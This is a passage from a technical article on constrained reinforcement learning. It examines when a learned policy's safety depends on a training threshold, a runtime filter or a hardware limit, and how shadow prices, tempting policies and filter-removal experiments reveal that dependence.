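# When a learned policy is safe only because a limit holds it back: testing safety under looser and later limits

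## What it means for a policy to depend on a limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions, usually a neural network that maps each observation to an action. Engineers who put such policies in charge of robots, vehicles or industrial plant nearly always add limits. They may cap the expected damage during training, install a mechanism that blocks unsafe commands, or give the policy a machine too weak to do much harm. If a policy has a clean safety record under those limits, one usually cannot tell from the record whether the policy produces safe actions by itself or the limits stopped the harmful ones.

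Take two delivery vans that learned policies drive, each with a speed governor set at 80 km/h. On an open road their speed records are identical: 80 km/h, hour after hour. The steady van's policy commands 80. The full-throttle van's policy holds the throttle wide open, and the governor cuts the fuel at 80. Now a mechanic sets both governors 5% higher. The steady van stays at 80 and the full-throttle van settles at 84. Or suppose the setting stays at 80 but the governor reacts half a second late. If the full-throttle van is still gaining one metre per second every second at that point, it overshoots by about 1.8 km/h each time it comes up to the limit, while the steady van's speed trace does not change at all. Lowering the governors to 76 would have slowed both vans alike and revealed nothing. (A log of the governor's interventions would have told the vans apart, but a speed record does not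 contain one.)

Governors like this are common on heavy vehicles. An amendment proposal from the UNECE, the United Nations body that drafts international vehicle regulations, describes them as systems that limit road speed mainly by controlling the fuel fed to the engine. An early directive of what is now the European Union defined the limitation speed as the speed at which the vehicle does not respond to further pressure on the accelerator. A lorry driver can therefore keep the pedal on the floor all day without this showing in the speed record.

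### Reward, cost and threshold

The formal version starts from a Markov decision process. At each step *t* the agent observes a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r(s, a)*, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number, the cost *c(s, a)*, which measures whatever the designer counts as unsafe. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, a policy π has an expected total reward and an expected total cost:

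$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

and the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

The threshold is *d*. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way of solving this, which folds the constraint into the objective as $\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\pi\, J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)$. The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The next section covers its value at the optimum, called the shadow price.

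The constraint holds on average. If a collision counts as 1,000 units of cost and happens on one trip in a thousand, it adds only one unit to the expected cost, so a policy that allows it can still meet a threshold of 2. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) therefore calls the guarantee statistical. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object to it because a policy can satisfy a CMDP's constraint on average and still occasionally fail catastrophically.

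A threshold affects the best policy only if exceeding it would bring more reward. Suppose a delivery policy can use three driving styles, or mix them from trip to trip. Cautious driving earns 8 units of reward at an expected cost of 0.5, brisk driving earns 10 at a cost of 2, and reckless driving earns 12 at a cost of 6. With *d* = 2, the best permitted policy drives briskly, and the limit is binding because a higher threshold would allow some reckless trips and so more reward. With *d* = 7, the limit is slack because the best permitted policy is the reckless one, which a learner that ignored cost would also choose. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call policies "tempting" if they have higher reward than the best permitted one, and they point out that a problem with no tempting policies reduces to ordinary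 reinforcement learning. "Slack" therefore means only that the threshold doesn't change the best policy, which may still be harmful.

### Three places for a limit

A threshold in the training objective has an effect only while training runs. Once an engineer freezes the network's parameters, the network computes the same actions whether the threshold *d* is 2 or 20. Raising the threshold then permits some policies that were forbidden but changes no policy's behaviour, so the finding that a frozen policy "stayed safe under a looser training threshold" would be uninformative. Other policies take the threshold as an input, which lets an operator choose it after training. Changing the threshold immediately changes these policies' actions, and how sensibly it does so depends on whether training covered similar values. If engineers retrain a policy under the looser threshold, the optimiser searches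 the newly permitted behaviours for reward.

A runtime filter works on the finished policy's output. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) breaks it into a monitor that scores the risk of the current state and proposed action, a fallback policy that can supply a safe action, and a rule for stepping in. The simplest kind, a shield, just strikes out the forbidden actions. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write the shielded policy as

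$$\pi^{S}(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(a\mid s)\,S(s,a),$$

where *S* is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, and *Z* rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. (If the shield forbids every action, a default policy takes over.)

The formula shows why we can learn so little about a policy from a filtered record. Suppose a van is closing on a parked lorry, and its policy gives probability 0.7 to accelerating, 0.2 to braking and 0.1 to steering round. The shield forbids accelerating, so *Z* is 0.3, and the van brakes with probability 2/3 and steers round with probability 1/3. A second policy that never accelerates, and brakes and steers with those same probabilities, would produce the same driving. Without the shield, the first policy would accelerate at the lorry 70% of the time and the second never would.

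Changing the filter therefore changes a frozen policy's behaviour at once. If the filter is loosened, the policy's proposals in any given state stay the same, but more of them get through. The van soon reaches states that the old filter kept it out of, where its proposals may be poor for lack of training. If the policy takes the filter's setting as an input, its proposals can change too, so the observed behaviour can reflect both the new proposals and the looser filter.

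Retraining a policy behind a different filter has subtler effects. Oh and colleagues treat the filter, φ, as part of the environment, so taking action *a* in state *s* leads to the same next state and reward as taking φ(*s*, *a*). If the filter turns "accelerate" into "brake", proposing either action brings the same result, and the training signal doesn't favour braking. Which one the policy learns to propose is then more or less an accident, unless the designer adds a penalty for interventions. *FAITH* (2026) accepts this deliberately. It trains its task policy through a filter, with no safety term in the task reward, so that safety never competes with performance inside the policy. Behind a looser filter, the newly allowed actions would start to have their own consequences, and a retrained policy would use those that increase its reward.

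The third place is the agent's surroundings, meaning what it can access, what resources it can use, and what its hardware can physically do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on runtime filters for aircraft and other machines, describes the hardware case. An actuator accepts commands only within a range, say from −1 to 1, and clamps anything outside it to the nearest end. A network that outputs 3 and a network that outputs 1 therefore both deliver 1. If the actuator is replaced by one with a range of −2 to 2, the first network delivers 2 and the second still delivers 1. A van's engine power is a limit of this kind. The governor is also hardware, but it belongs with the runtime filters because it measures the speed and overrides the pedal.

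Limits in the surroundings are less predictable than filters when someone loosens them. A frozen policy that has been pushing against the limit moves past the old boundary immediately, while one that stopped trying a locked door early in training may go straight past the door after someone unlocks it. A threshold input makes no difference here unless the added freedom shows up in what the network observes, though a retrained policy will find the door if there is reward behind it. A tighter limit is also not always safer. Hobbs and colleagues show that a vehicle approaching a wall with a maximum braking of 1 unit has a highest safe speed of √(2*D*) at distance *D*, which is 4 at a distance of 8. Halving the maximum braking tightens the hardware limit in the ordinary sense, but it lowers the highest safe speed at that distance to about 2.8, so a policy that still arrives at 4 hits the wall.

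### Dependence and what resembles it

The clearest definition of dependence comes from work on runtime filters. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, call an agent dependent on its filter if it needs the filter for safe and successful behaviour in deployment. Their test follows directly: freeze the policy, run it with the filter on and with the filter off, and look for a marked drop in return and success. (Whether agents become dependent they answer with "Sometimes"; the measurements come in the section on switching the limit off.)

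The definition carries over to limits of other kinds and to changes milder than removal. Write *H*(π, *L*) for the harm that a frozen policy π does under a limit *L*. For an altered limit *L′*, which may be looser, later or absent, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = H(\pi, L') - H(\pi, L),$$

together with the matching change in how often the policy completes its task. A policy is dependent on its limit when its safety or its success falls markedly under *L′*. In the example of the vans, with excess speed standing in for harm, the 5% change gives a Δ of 4 km/h for the full-throttle van and zero for the steady one. How large a Δ counts as marked is a judgement about the application. The verdict also belongs to a particular change: a policy may shrug off a 5% loosening and fail completely without the filter.

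A policy's dependence on a limit is different from whether the limit is binding. Binding is a property of a problem's optimum, while dependence is a property of one trained policy, which is never quite optimal. A frozen policy trained under a binding threshold has its restraint in its own parameters, so it stays restrained without the threshold. A policy can also depend on a limit that is slack. Suppose a filter stops a van from hitting walls, in a task where a crash would end the delivery and lose the reward anyway. Loosening the filter doesn't raise the attainable reward, so the limit is slack, but a policy trained behind it may never have learned to brake because the filter always did the braking. Practice near walls would correct that ignorance. It would not correct the full-throttle van, which depends on its governor because driving faster earns more reward, as long as that remains true.

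A policy can fail the comparison without being dependent on its limit. For example, if the governor happened to smooth the throttle and save fuel, a policy may earn less without it but still deliver its parcels and hurt nobody. Return alone is a poor guide to dependence. In the spacecraft-docking tasks of Hamilton and colleagues, the evaluation return includes a penalty for exceeding the maximum velocity, so a lower return may reflect either an unsafe approach or a clumsy one. Evaluators therefore have to check violations and completed tasks separately.

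A general lack of robustness is harder to separate from dependence on a limit. Liu and colleagues leave the constraint and the true state of the world unchanged and corrupt only what the policy observes, as a faulty sensor would. They find that policies that were optimal under the constraint become unsafe. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), who train robots for competitive games in *Turning Safety into Competence*, mention that a policy that keeps within its cost budget against its training opponents may exceed it against an opponent it has never met. The limit stays the same in both cases. An experiment can address this by varying the limit with sensors and opponents fixed, then varying the sensors or opponents with the limit fixed. The two problems still overlap, because removing a filter sends the policy into unfamiliar states, and some of the failures that follow occur because those states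 are unfamiliar.

A badly chosen limit does its damage while it is in force. If the governors are set at 80 on a street where 50 is safe, both vans are dangerous, but only one depends on its governor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) notes that a constraint consists of a cost function as well as a threshold, so a designer can get either one wrong. A constraint that is too strict can make an agent useless. Shperberg and colleagues note that too low a threshold can produce an agent that avoids mistakes by not moving, and that an inaccurate shield may reject the best safe action along with the dangerous ones.

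### Where the burden of safety goes

A policy can depend on a filter without being defective. Oh and colleagues consider a perfect filter, which blocks every action leading out of the safe region and leaves all others alone. They prove that a policy that is optimal behind such a filter earns as much in the long run as the best policy that is safe by itself, provided it always runs through the same filter. They tested the approach on a simulated car in two tasks, with five training runs for each method. One filter simulated each proposed action and checked that the car could still come safely to a stop. It allowed no violations, and the final return equalled or exceeded that of two standard methods without a filter. Another filter needed less computation because it relied on a learned estimate of safety. It let some violations through, though fewer than either of the standard methods. The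 theorem does not cover the policy run without its filter, so the two should be certified together.

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that computes the set of actions it will allow before each decision. If the chance that the set contains even one bad action is at most α at every step, and the safety case made at design time fails with probability at most η, then the chance of any violation over *T* steps is at most *T*α + η. For a thousand steps, with α at one in a million and η at one in ten thousand, the bound is 0.0011. It holds for every policy, including one designed to defeat the filter, so engineers can retrain or swap the policy without repeating the safety argument. This is especially useful for a van fleet that gets new software every month.

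The drawback is that safety now depends on the filter meeting several conditions. It has to be the only route to the controls, or the bound no longer holds. It has to vet the whole set of allowed actions together, not just each proposal separately. In an example from Wan and colleagues, every available action is bad and the filter wrongly passes each with probability 5%. A policy that keeps proposing actions until one passes succeeds 40% of the time within ten independent attempts and 92% within fifty, even without ill intent. The filter also has to be able to distinguish situations that call for opposite decisions. If two such situations look identical to it, it cannot be both reliable and useful, however long it observes. Finally, it has to operate where its assumptions hold. Outside those conditions, according to *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), the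 filter keeps acting but nothing is guaranteed.

Regulators can also leave responsibility with the driver, as European Union rules on intelligent speed assistance do. The system alerts drivers to the posted limit, but the rules treat it as best-effort help and hold the driver always responsible for obeying traffic rules. It is not designed for drivers to rely on it completely. Hobbs and colleagues take a middle position. They think a runtime filter relieves the main controller of safety standards that may not suit it, but engineers still need some confidence in the controller.

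Their tutorial opens with a case where safety depended entirely on the filter. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate of descent, the plane would have fallen more than 450 feet farther if the system had reacted half a second later.

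## What theory predicts when a threshold is loosened

Loosening a training threshold does not change a frozen policy, so the theory is about retraining. It compares the best policy under the old threshold with the best policy under the new one. Its predictions about reward and cost are quite precise, but its predictions about harm are much weaker because harm does not appear in the equations.

An invented example makes the difference concrete. A controller acts once per episode and picks one of three actions, possibly at random:

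| Action | Reward | Cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 50 |

The designer cares about harm, but the training algorithm has no access to it. The designer instead constrains the cost, which is easy to measure. The cost rises by 1 both from A to B and from B to C, so it badly understates how much worse C is.

### From policies to visits

A policy's expected reward is a nonlinear function of its action probabilities. Suppose a van collects a parcel only if it turns left at two junctions in a row. A policy that always turns left earns 1, and a policy that never does earns 0. Averaging their probabilities at each junction gives a policy that turns left half the time at each. Its expected reward is 1/4, which is less than 1/2, the average of the two original rewards.

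The standard remedy is to describe a policy by how often it does each thing. Its occupancy measure is the share of discounted time it spends in state *s* taking action *a*:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Reward and cost then become weighted sums, for example $J_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. If we average the visits of the two van policies, half of the trips reach the second junction and all of those turn left there. A policy that turns left half the time at the first junction and always at the second has the same visits, and it earns 1/2 (ignoring discounting).

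For problems with finitely many states and actions, Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, turn the whole CMDP into a linear programme over ρ. They minimise a cost, but with a reward to maximise the programme reads

$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

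$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.$$

Here μ(*s*) is the probability of starting in *s*, and *P* gives the probabilities of moving between states. The last line requires the time spent in a state to equal the starts there plus the transitions into it. Every ρ that meets this requirement belongs to some policy, given by $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$.

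The threshold *d* appears only on the right-hand side of one inequality. Loosening it moves that inequality's flat boundary outwards through the set of possible visit patterns, but leaves the set itself unchanged.

### The best reward at each threshold

The perturbation function *P*(*d*) is the highest reward that any policy can earn with an expected cost of at most *d*. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this function is concave, so each further unit of loosening adds no more reward than the unit before it.

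To see why, take the best policies for two thresholds, *d*₁ and *d*₂, and average their occupancy measures with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy has this average as its occupancy measure. Cost and reward are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy's cost is at most *wd*₁ + (1 − *w*)*d*₂ and its reward is exactly *wP*(*d*₁) + (1 − *w*)*P*(*d*₂). The best policy for the threshold *wd*₁ + (1 − *w*)*d*₂ earns at least that much.

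In the three-action example, *P* rises linearly from 1 at *d* = 0 to 5 at *d* = 1, then linearly to 7 at *d* = 2, and is constant after that. Its slopes on these three intervals are 4, 2 and 0.

Paternain and colleagues wanted concavity for what it implies about penalties. If some policy also meets the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition), the constrained problem and its penalised version have the same value:

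$$P(d)=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big].$$

This is the "zero duality gap" of their title. It also explains the shadow price. Let λ\* be the multiplier that attains the minimum. No policy's penalised score exceeds *P*(*d*), so $J_r(\pi)\le P(d)+\lambda^*(J_c(\pi)-d)$ for every policy, and therefore

$$P(d')\le P(d)+\lambda^*(d'-d)\quad\text{for every other threshold } d'.$$

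A straight line of slope λ\* thus touches the curve at *d* and lies on or above it everywhere else. If the curve is smooth at *d*, the only such line is the tangent, so λ\* is the slope of *P* at *d*.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version, which also covers corners. The example has a corner at *d* = 1, where a line of any slope between 2 and 4 fits. Tightening the threshold from there loses 4 units of reward per unit of cost, and loosening it gains 2. An algorithm may settle on a multiplier of 3.5, which is valid, but an engineer who took it for the gain from loosening would overestimate that gain by 75%.

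The inequality holds for large changes too. Loosening by *x* raises reward by at most λ\**x*, so if the shadow price is small, a modest loosening cannot raise reward much.

All this relies on policies that can randomise. If the controller must always take the same action, *P* becomes a step function, equal to 5 for every threshold from 1 up to just under 2, then 7. At *d* = 1.5 the best deterministic policy earns 5 while the penalised problem has a value of 6, which leaves a gap of 1.

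Neural networks fall somewhere in between. Paternain and colleagues prove that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of ε in every state, it can match that policy's occupancy measure to within ε/(1 − γ). They conclude that a flexible enough network loses almost nothing. This is true as ε approaches 0, but the bound is loose when the discount factor γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1, and the largest possible difference between two occupancy measures is 2.

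### Tempting policies and the full budget

Liu and colleagues analyze the same structure through tempting policies, which earn more reward than the best permitted policy, π\*. Their Lemma 1 shows that every tempting policy breaks the constraint. Otherwise it would be permitted and would earn more than the best permitted policy, which is impossible.

The converse is false. At *d* = 1, a controller that picks A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time has a cost of 1.2 and a reward of 4.6. It violates the constraint and has a lower reward than B, so optimising for reward would not favour it.

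Their Lemma 2 is more informative. If tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy costs exactly *d*. Suppose it cost less. Then take any tempting policy π′ and follow it on a fraction

$$\alpha=\frac{d-J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi^*)}$$

of episodes, with π\* on the rest. The mixture costs exactly *d* and earns more than π\*, which contradicts the assumption that π\* was best. If someone claims that B is optimal at *d* = 1.5, for instance, α comes to one half, and tossing a coin between B and C earns 6 where B earns 5.

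This proof needs policies that toss a coin at the start of an episode and remember the result to the end, so Liu and colleagues enlarge the class of policies by adding an indicator that the policy carries through the episode. They also argue that most environments don't need the enlargement, because the achievable pairs of reward and cost usually form a connected set, and so some ordinary policy has a cost exactly equal to the threshold. That doesn't seem to be enough, because an ordinary policy with that cost may still get less reward than one with a lower cost.

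A newer theorem closes this gap for finite problems. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider all stationary policies, meaning those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. They assume that some policy meets the threshold and that no policy with the highest unconstrained reward does, which is equivalent to assuming that tempting policies exist. Every constrained optimum then has a cost of exactly *d*. They use the same mixture as Liu and colleagues but average occupancy measures instead of episodes. A stationary policy can reproduce the averaged visits without memory, as in the example of the van at the two junctions.

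How far this applies to neural networks depends on which policies the network can represent. Fan and colleagues extend the theorem only to policy classes that can attain the true constrained optimum, which deterministic policies in the three-action example can't do. At *d* = 1.5 the best deterministic policy is B, which leaves half a unit of the budget unused even though C is tempting.

Both results concern expected cost, and Liu and colleagues note themselves that a single episode needn't satisfy the constraint.

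The lemmas give the firmest prediction available about loosening a threshold. If tempting policies remain under the new threshold, the retrained optimal policy uses all of the added budget, even if the designer meant it as a reserve for bad days.

### How far the policy has to move

The cost of the optimal policy therefore rises by exactly the amount allowed, but its behaviour may change a little or a lot. Zadorojniy and Shwartz analyse how much it changes in finite problems in some detail. They call an optimal policy robust if a small change in the constraint requires only a small change in the policy.

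A problem with one constraint has an optimal policy that picks a single action in every state except one, where it mixes two actions with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*. As *q* goes from 0 to 1, the policy's cost covers a range of values. Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove that for every threshold in that range, some value of *q* makes the policy optimal. An engineer who loosens the threshold within the range therefore only has to change *q* to keep the policy optimal.

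This follows from the optimality conditions of the linear programme, which assign a number to each state-action pair. The number is zero if the optimum uses the pair and at least zero if it doesn't. It measures roughly how much using the pair would worsen the objective. The threshold doesn't appear in the formula for these numbers, so any policy that uses only pairs the optimum uses also meets the conditions, and it is optimal when the threshold equals its own cost.

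In the example, when *d* is between 1 and 2, the optimal policy mixes B and C, and loosening the threshold only shifts weight from B to C. At exactly *d* = 1, the optimal policy uses only B, so loosening the threshold adds C, which the old policy never used, and the theorem no longer applies.

Here the new policy is still close to the old one, but Zadorojniy and Shwartz warn that after a tiny change in the constraint, a better policy may exist that is "quite far" from the old one. This can happen when the better policy visits places the old one never did. Suppose a van can take the main road, for a reward of 5 and a cost of 1, or turn into an alley. In the alley it can crawl, for a reward of 4 and a cost of 1, or race, for a reward of 7 and a cost of 2. At *d* = 1 the best policy always takes the main road, so what it would do in the alley makes no difference, and training may have left it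 at crawling. At *d* = 1.01 the best policy enters the alley on 1% of trips and races every time, for an average reward of 5.02. If training had left the old policy at crawling, a 1% loosening would change the van's behaviour in the alley from always crawling to always racing.

The expected cost changes by only 0.01. But even at the old threshold of *d* = 1, a policy that would crawl in the alley and one that would race there are both optimal, and their records are identical until a road closure sends them into it.

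A designer can also get numbers other than the thresholds wrong. Shwartz and Altman (1991) examined how the optimal value and policy respond to small changes in the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the cost functions. They had adaptive controllers in mind, which routinely have errors in the last two.

### What happens to harm

Applied to the three-action example, these results give the following best policies:

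| Threshold | Best policy | Reward | Reward gained per unit of loosening | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% A, 50% B | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | B | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 90% B, 10% C | 5.2 | 2 | 5.9 |
| 1.5 | 50% B, 50% C | 6 | 2 | 25.5 |
| 2 | C | 7 | 0 | 50 |

When the threshold rises from 1 to 1.1, all of the theory's predictions hold: the cost rises by 0.1, the reward rises by 2 × 0.1, and the policy moves a tenth of its probability from one action to another. The harm, which the theory does not cover, rises from 1 to 5.9.

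The shadow price doesn't show how much harm loosening the limit will add. The price is 4 below *d* = 1, where each unit of loosening adds 1 unit of harm, and 2 between *d* = 1 and *d* = 2, where each unit adds 49. An engineer who used the price to judge which loosening was more dangerous would get the order backwards. At *d* = 2 the price drops to zero because the policy already takes the most harmful action every time and has nothing left to gain, so a zero price doesn't show that the policy is safe. If C did 2 units of harm instead of 50, every column except the last would stay the same.

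So the shadow price measures how much more reward an optimiser can gain per unit of extra cost allowed. It is evidence about harm only if the designer has separate reason to believe that cost and harm rise together.

Deterministic policies behave differently, and in one way worse, because nothing changes until the threshold reaches 2, when the harm jumps from 1 to 50. An engineer who retrained the controller at 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9 would find the same behaviour each time and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

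Maximising the penalised objective during training does not always identify the optimal policy. For thresholds strictly between 1 and 2, the only valid multiplier is 2. At that multiplier, B scores 5 − 2 × 1 = 3 and C scores 7 − 2 × 2 = 3, so every mixture of the two also scores 3. The threshold is needed to determine which mixture is optimal.

Such ties are common in constrained problems. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that every optimal policy of a constrained problem also maximises the penalised objective at the right multiplier, but that far more policies can maximise that objective than solve the constrained problem. In their example, an agent moving among three places must spend at least a third of its time at each of two, and as much as possible at the third. At the right multipliers, every policy gets the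 same penalised score.

Many training algorithms alternate between improving the policy for the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier according to the cost. Suppose such an algorithm trains the three-action controller at *d* = 1.1. A multiplier slightly below 2 makes C the best action, and one slightly above 2 makes B the best. If the policy responds fully each time, training swings between pure B and pure C, with about a tenth of the time on C, and only the average meets the threshold. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed this kind of switching in the three-place task. They conclude that one can't, in general, stop such a method at some iteration and claim that the current policy is close to optimal. An engineer who froze the three-action controller at the wrong moment would deploy pure C. (A learner that takes small steps, or that favours randomised policies, may swing less.)

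Their remedy is to give the policy the multiplier as an input and keep updating the multiplier after deployment. They tested it on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. But such a policy depends on the update in the sense of the previous section. If the update stopped while the multiplier was below 2, the three-action controller would choose C every time.

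### From "on the boundary" to "fragile"

Liu and colleagues infer from Lemma 2 that the optimal policy in a tempting problem will be vulnerable, because it lies on the safety boundary. They later attacked trained policies, and those results belong with the other experiments. The inference itself needs several premises besides the lemma.

This prediction assumes that training has reached the boundary. The theorems describe global optima, and real training often stops short of them. On the one navigation task that Fan and colleagues tried, two existing methods produced policies well inside the permitted region, which left an unplanned safety margin. Their own algorithm removes this margin because its update includes a term that lowers the expected cost when it is above the threshold and raises it when it is below. It earned the highest reward of the three and stayed closest to the limit. As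 algorithms get better at using all the cost the threshold allows, policies will more often end up at the boundary, where Lemma 2 places them, and an error in the threshold will matter more.

The inference also needs the disturbance to increase the cost. A policy that costs exactly *d* violates the constraint after any increase, but a random disturbance may just as well make a van slower and more hesitant. This objection doesn't apply to attacks, because the attacker chooses the disturbance. It is also weak for retraining, because an optimiser with a looser threshold searches for higher reward, and by Lemma 1 any policy with a higher reward than the old optimum violates the old constraint.

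A policy is on the "boundary" when its expected cost equals the threshold, whether or not the van is near a wall. With the earlier collision cost of 1,000 units and a threshold of 1, this is true of a van that keeps well clear of obstacles except for a crash on one trip in a thousand, and also of a van that grazes the kerb on every trip at a cost of one unit. Expected cost is a different quantity from physical clearance and from the stability margins that control engineers calculate for delays, so a policy can have plenty of either while its expected cost is at the threshold.

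How fast harm grows beyond the threshold matters most, and on this point the critic of the inference has a good reply. Suppose that no action does more than *k* units of harm per unit of cost. Then a policy with an expected cost of *d′* does at most *kd′* units of harm on average. If harm equalled cost in the three-action example, loosening the threshold by 10%, from 1 to 1.1, would raise expected harm by only 10%, even though the optimum would still lie on the boundary, tempting policies would still exist and the shadow price would still be 2. Wear on a machine may behave roughly like this, and it would be odd to call a policy fragile in such a case.

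With the harms in the table, *k* is 25, because C does 50 units of harm at a cost of 2. The bound at *d* = 1.1 is then 27.5, far above the actual harm of 5.9, but it would at least have alerted the designer. The bound is hard to use because *k* depends on the worst action available, including actions the current policy never takes.

The inference therefore holds up well for constraint violations, because an optimal policy that uses its whole budget violates the constraint after any increase in cost. It holds for harm only where harm rises steeply past the threshold, and the CMDP contains no information about whether harm does so.

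### Choosing how far to relax

A designer who doesn't know the right threshold can also use the shadow price to choose one. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro start from constraints that may be too strict, or even impossible to satisfy together, and let the algorithm decide how far to relax them. The user supplies a relaxation cost *h*(*x*), a convex function that is zero for no relaxation and grows with the amount *x*. The algorithm then chooses the policy and *x* together to maximise *P*(*d* + *x*) − *h*(*x*).

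At the solution, which they call a resilient equilibrium, the shadow price equals the marginal cost of relaxing further:

$$\lambda^*(d+x)=h'(x).$$

Because *P* is concave, the shadow price falls or stays level as *x* grows, while the marginal cost *h′* rises or stays level. Ding and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, and that there is only one if *h* is strictly convex. Strong duality only has to hold for the relaxed problem, so the method can start from constraints that no policy satisfies.

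They give two algorithms that update the policy, the relaxation and the multiplier together. In the simpler one, the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* iterations, although individual policies may oscillate. The other has a guarantee for its final policy. On a randomly generated problem with 20 states and 5 actions, a higher penalty on relaxation led to less relaxation, as expected. They also tested a simulated robot that had to spend a minimum time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third, where the two minimums couldn't both be met. A method without relaxation produced a policy that left out the third area entirely. The resilient version relaxed the minimum times and covered all three areas.

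If the three-action example starts at *d* = 1, the relaxation cost can be quadratic, *h*(*x*) = α*x*², as in the paper's experiments. The shadow price above *d* = 1 is 2, so the equilibrium condition is 2 = 2α*x*, or *x* = 1/α. With α = 10, the method relaxes the threshold to 1.1 and the harm becomes 5.9. With α = 1, it relaxes the threshold to 2 and the harm becomes 50. A quadratic cost has zero slope at *x* = 0, so the method loosens the threshold at least slightly whenever doing so increases reward, whatever the value of α.

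A relaxation cost that matched the harm would do much better. It would rise by 1 per unit of threshold below *d* = 1 and by 49 per unit above it. If reward and harm are in the same units, the method would stay at *d* = 1, because the unit of loosening that ends there adds 4 reward and 1 harm, while the next would add 2 reward and 49 harm. (Ding and colleagues require a smooth function, so the user would have to round off the corner at *d* = 1.) But the user has to specify this function before training, which takes the same knowledge of harm that would have been enough to set the threshold correctly.

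## Experiments that switch the limit off

Running a frozen policy with its runtime filter on and then off is an easy way to test whether the policy depends on the filter, because it requires no retraining. Comparing that policy with one that learned without the filter, with the filter off for both, shows whether training behind the filter left a policy less able to keep itself safe. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions, as they do in one task of the largest experiment covered here.

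### Pendulums and spacecraft

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, ten in each of 88 set-ups. The ten agents in a set-up differed only in their random seed, which fixes the network's starting weights and the chance events of training. After training, each agent ran 100 test episodes with the filter on and 100 with it off, so each set-up's average in either condition covers 1,000 episodes.

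The easier task is to balance a pendulum within one radian of upright for 200 steps, and leaving that range ends the episode. The harder task, which Hamilton and colleagues ran in both two and three dimensions, is to dock a spacecraft. The craft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. Arriving faster counts as a crash. The craft must also obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

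The experiments compared four types of filter, which combine two ways of detecting danger with two ways of responding to it. An explicit filter checks the proposed action against a safe region that engineers worked out beforehand, while an implicit filter simulates a backup controller to see whether it could still keep the system safe after that action. A simplex filter responds by handing control to the backup controller at the last moment, while an active set-invariance filter (ASIF) makes the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. The pendulum task used only an implicit simplex filter, and the docking tasks used all four types.

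Hamilton and colleagues also trained agents in five ways. Two used no filter, one with a penalty for violations and one without. Three used a filter. One of these had no penalty, another penalised each intervention, and in the last the learning algorithm recorded the filter's corrected action as if the agent had chosen it. They repeated all this with two learning algorithms: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's recent actions, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and rewards varied behaviour.

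The clearest case of dependence comes from two-dimensional docking with PPO and the implicit simplex filter:

| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Violations per episode, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
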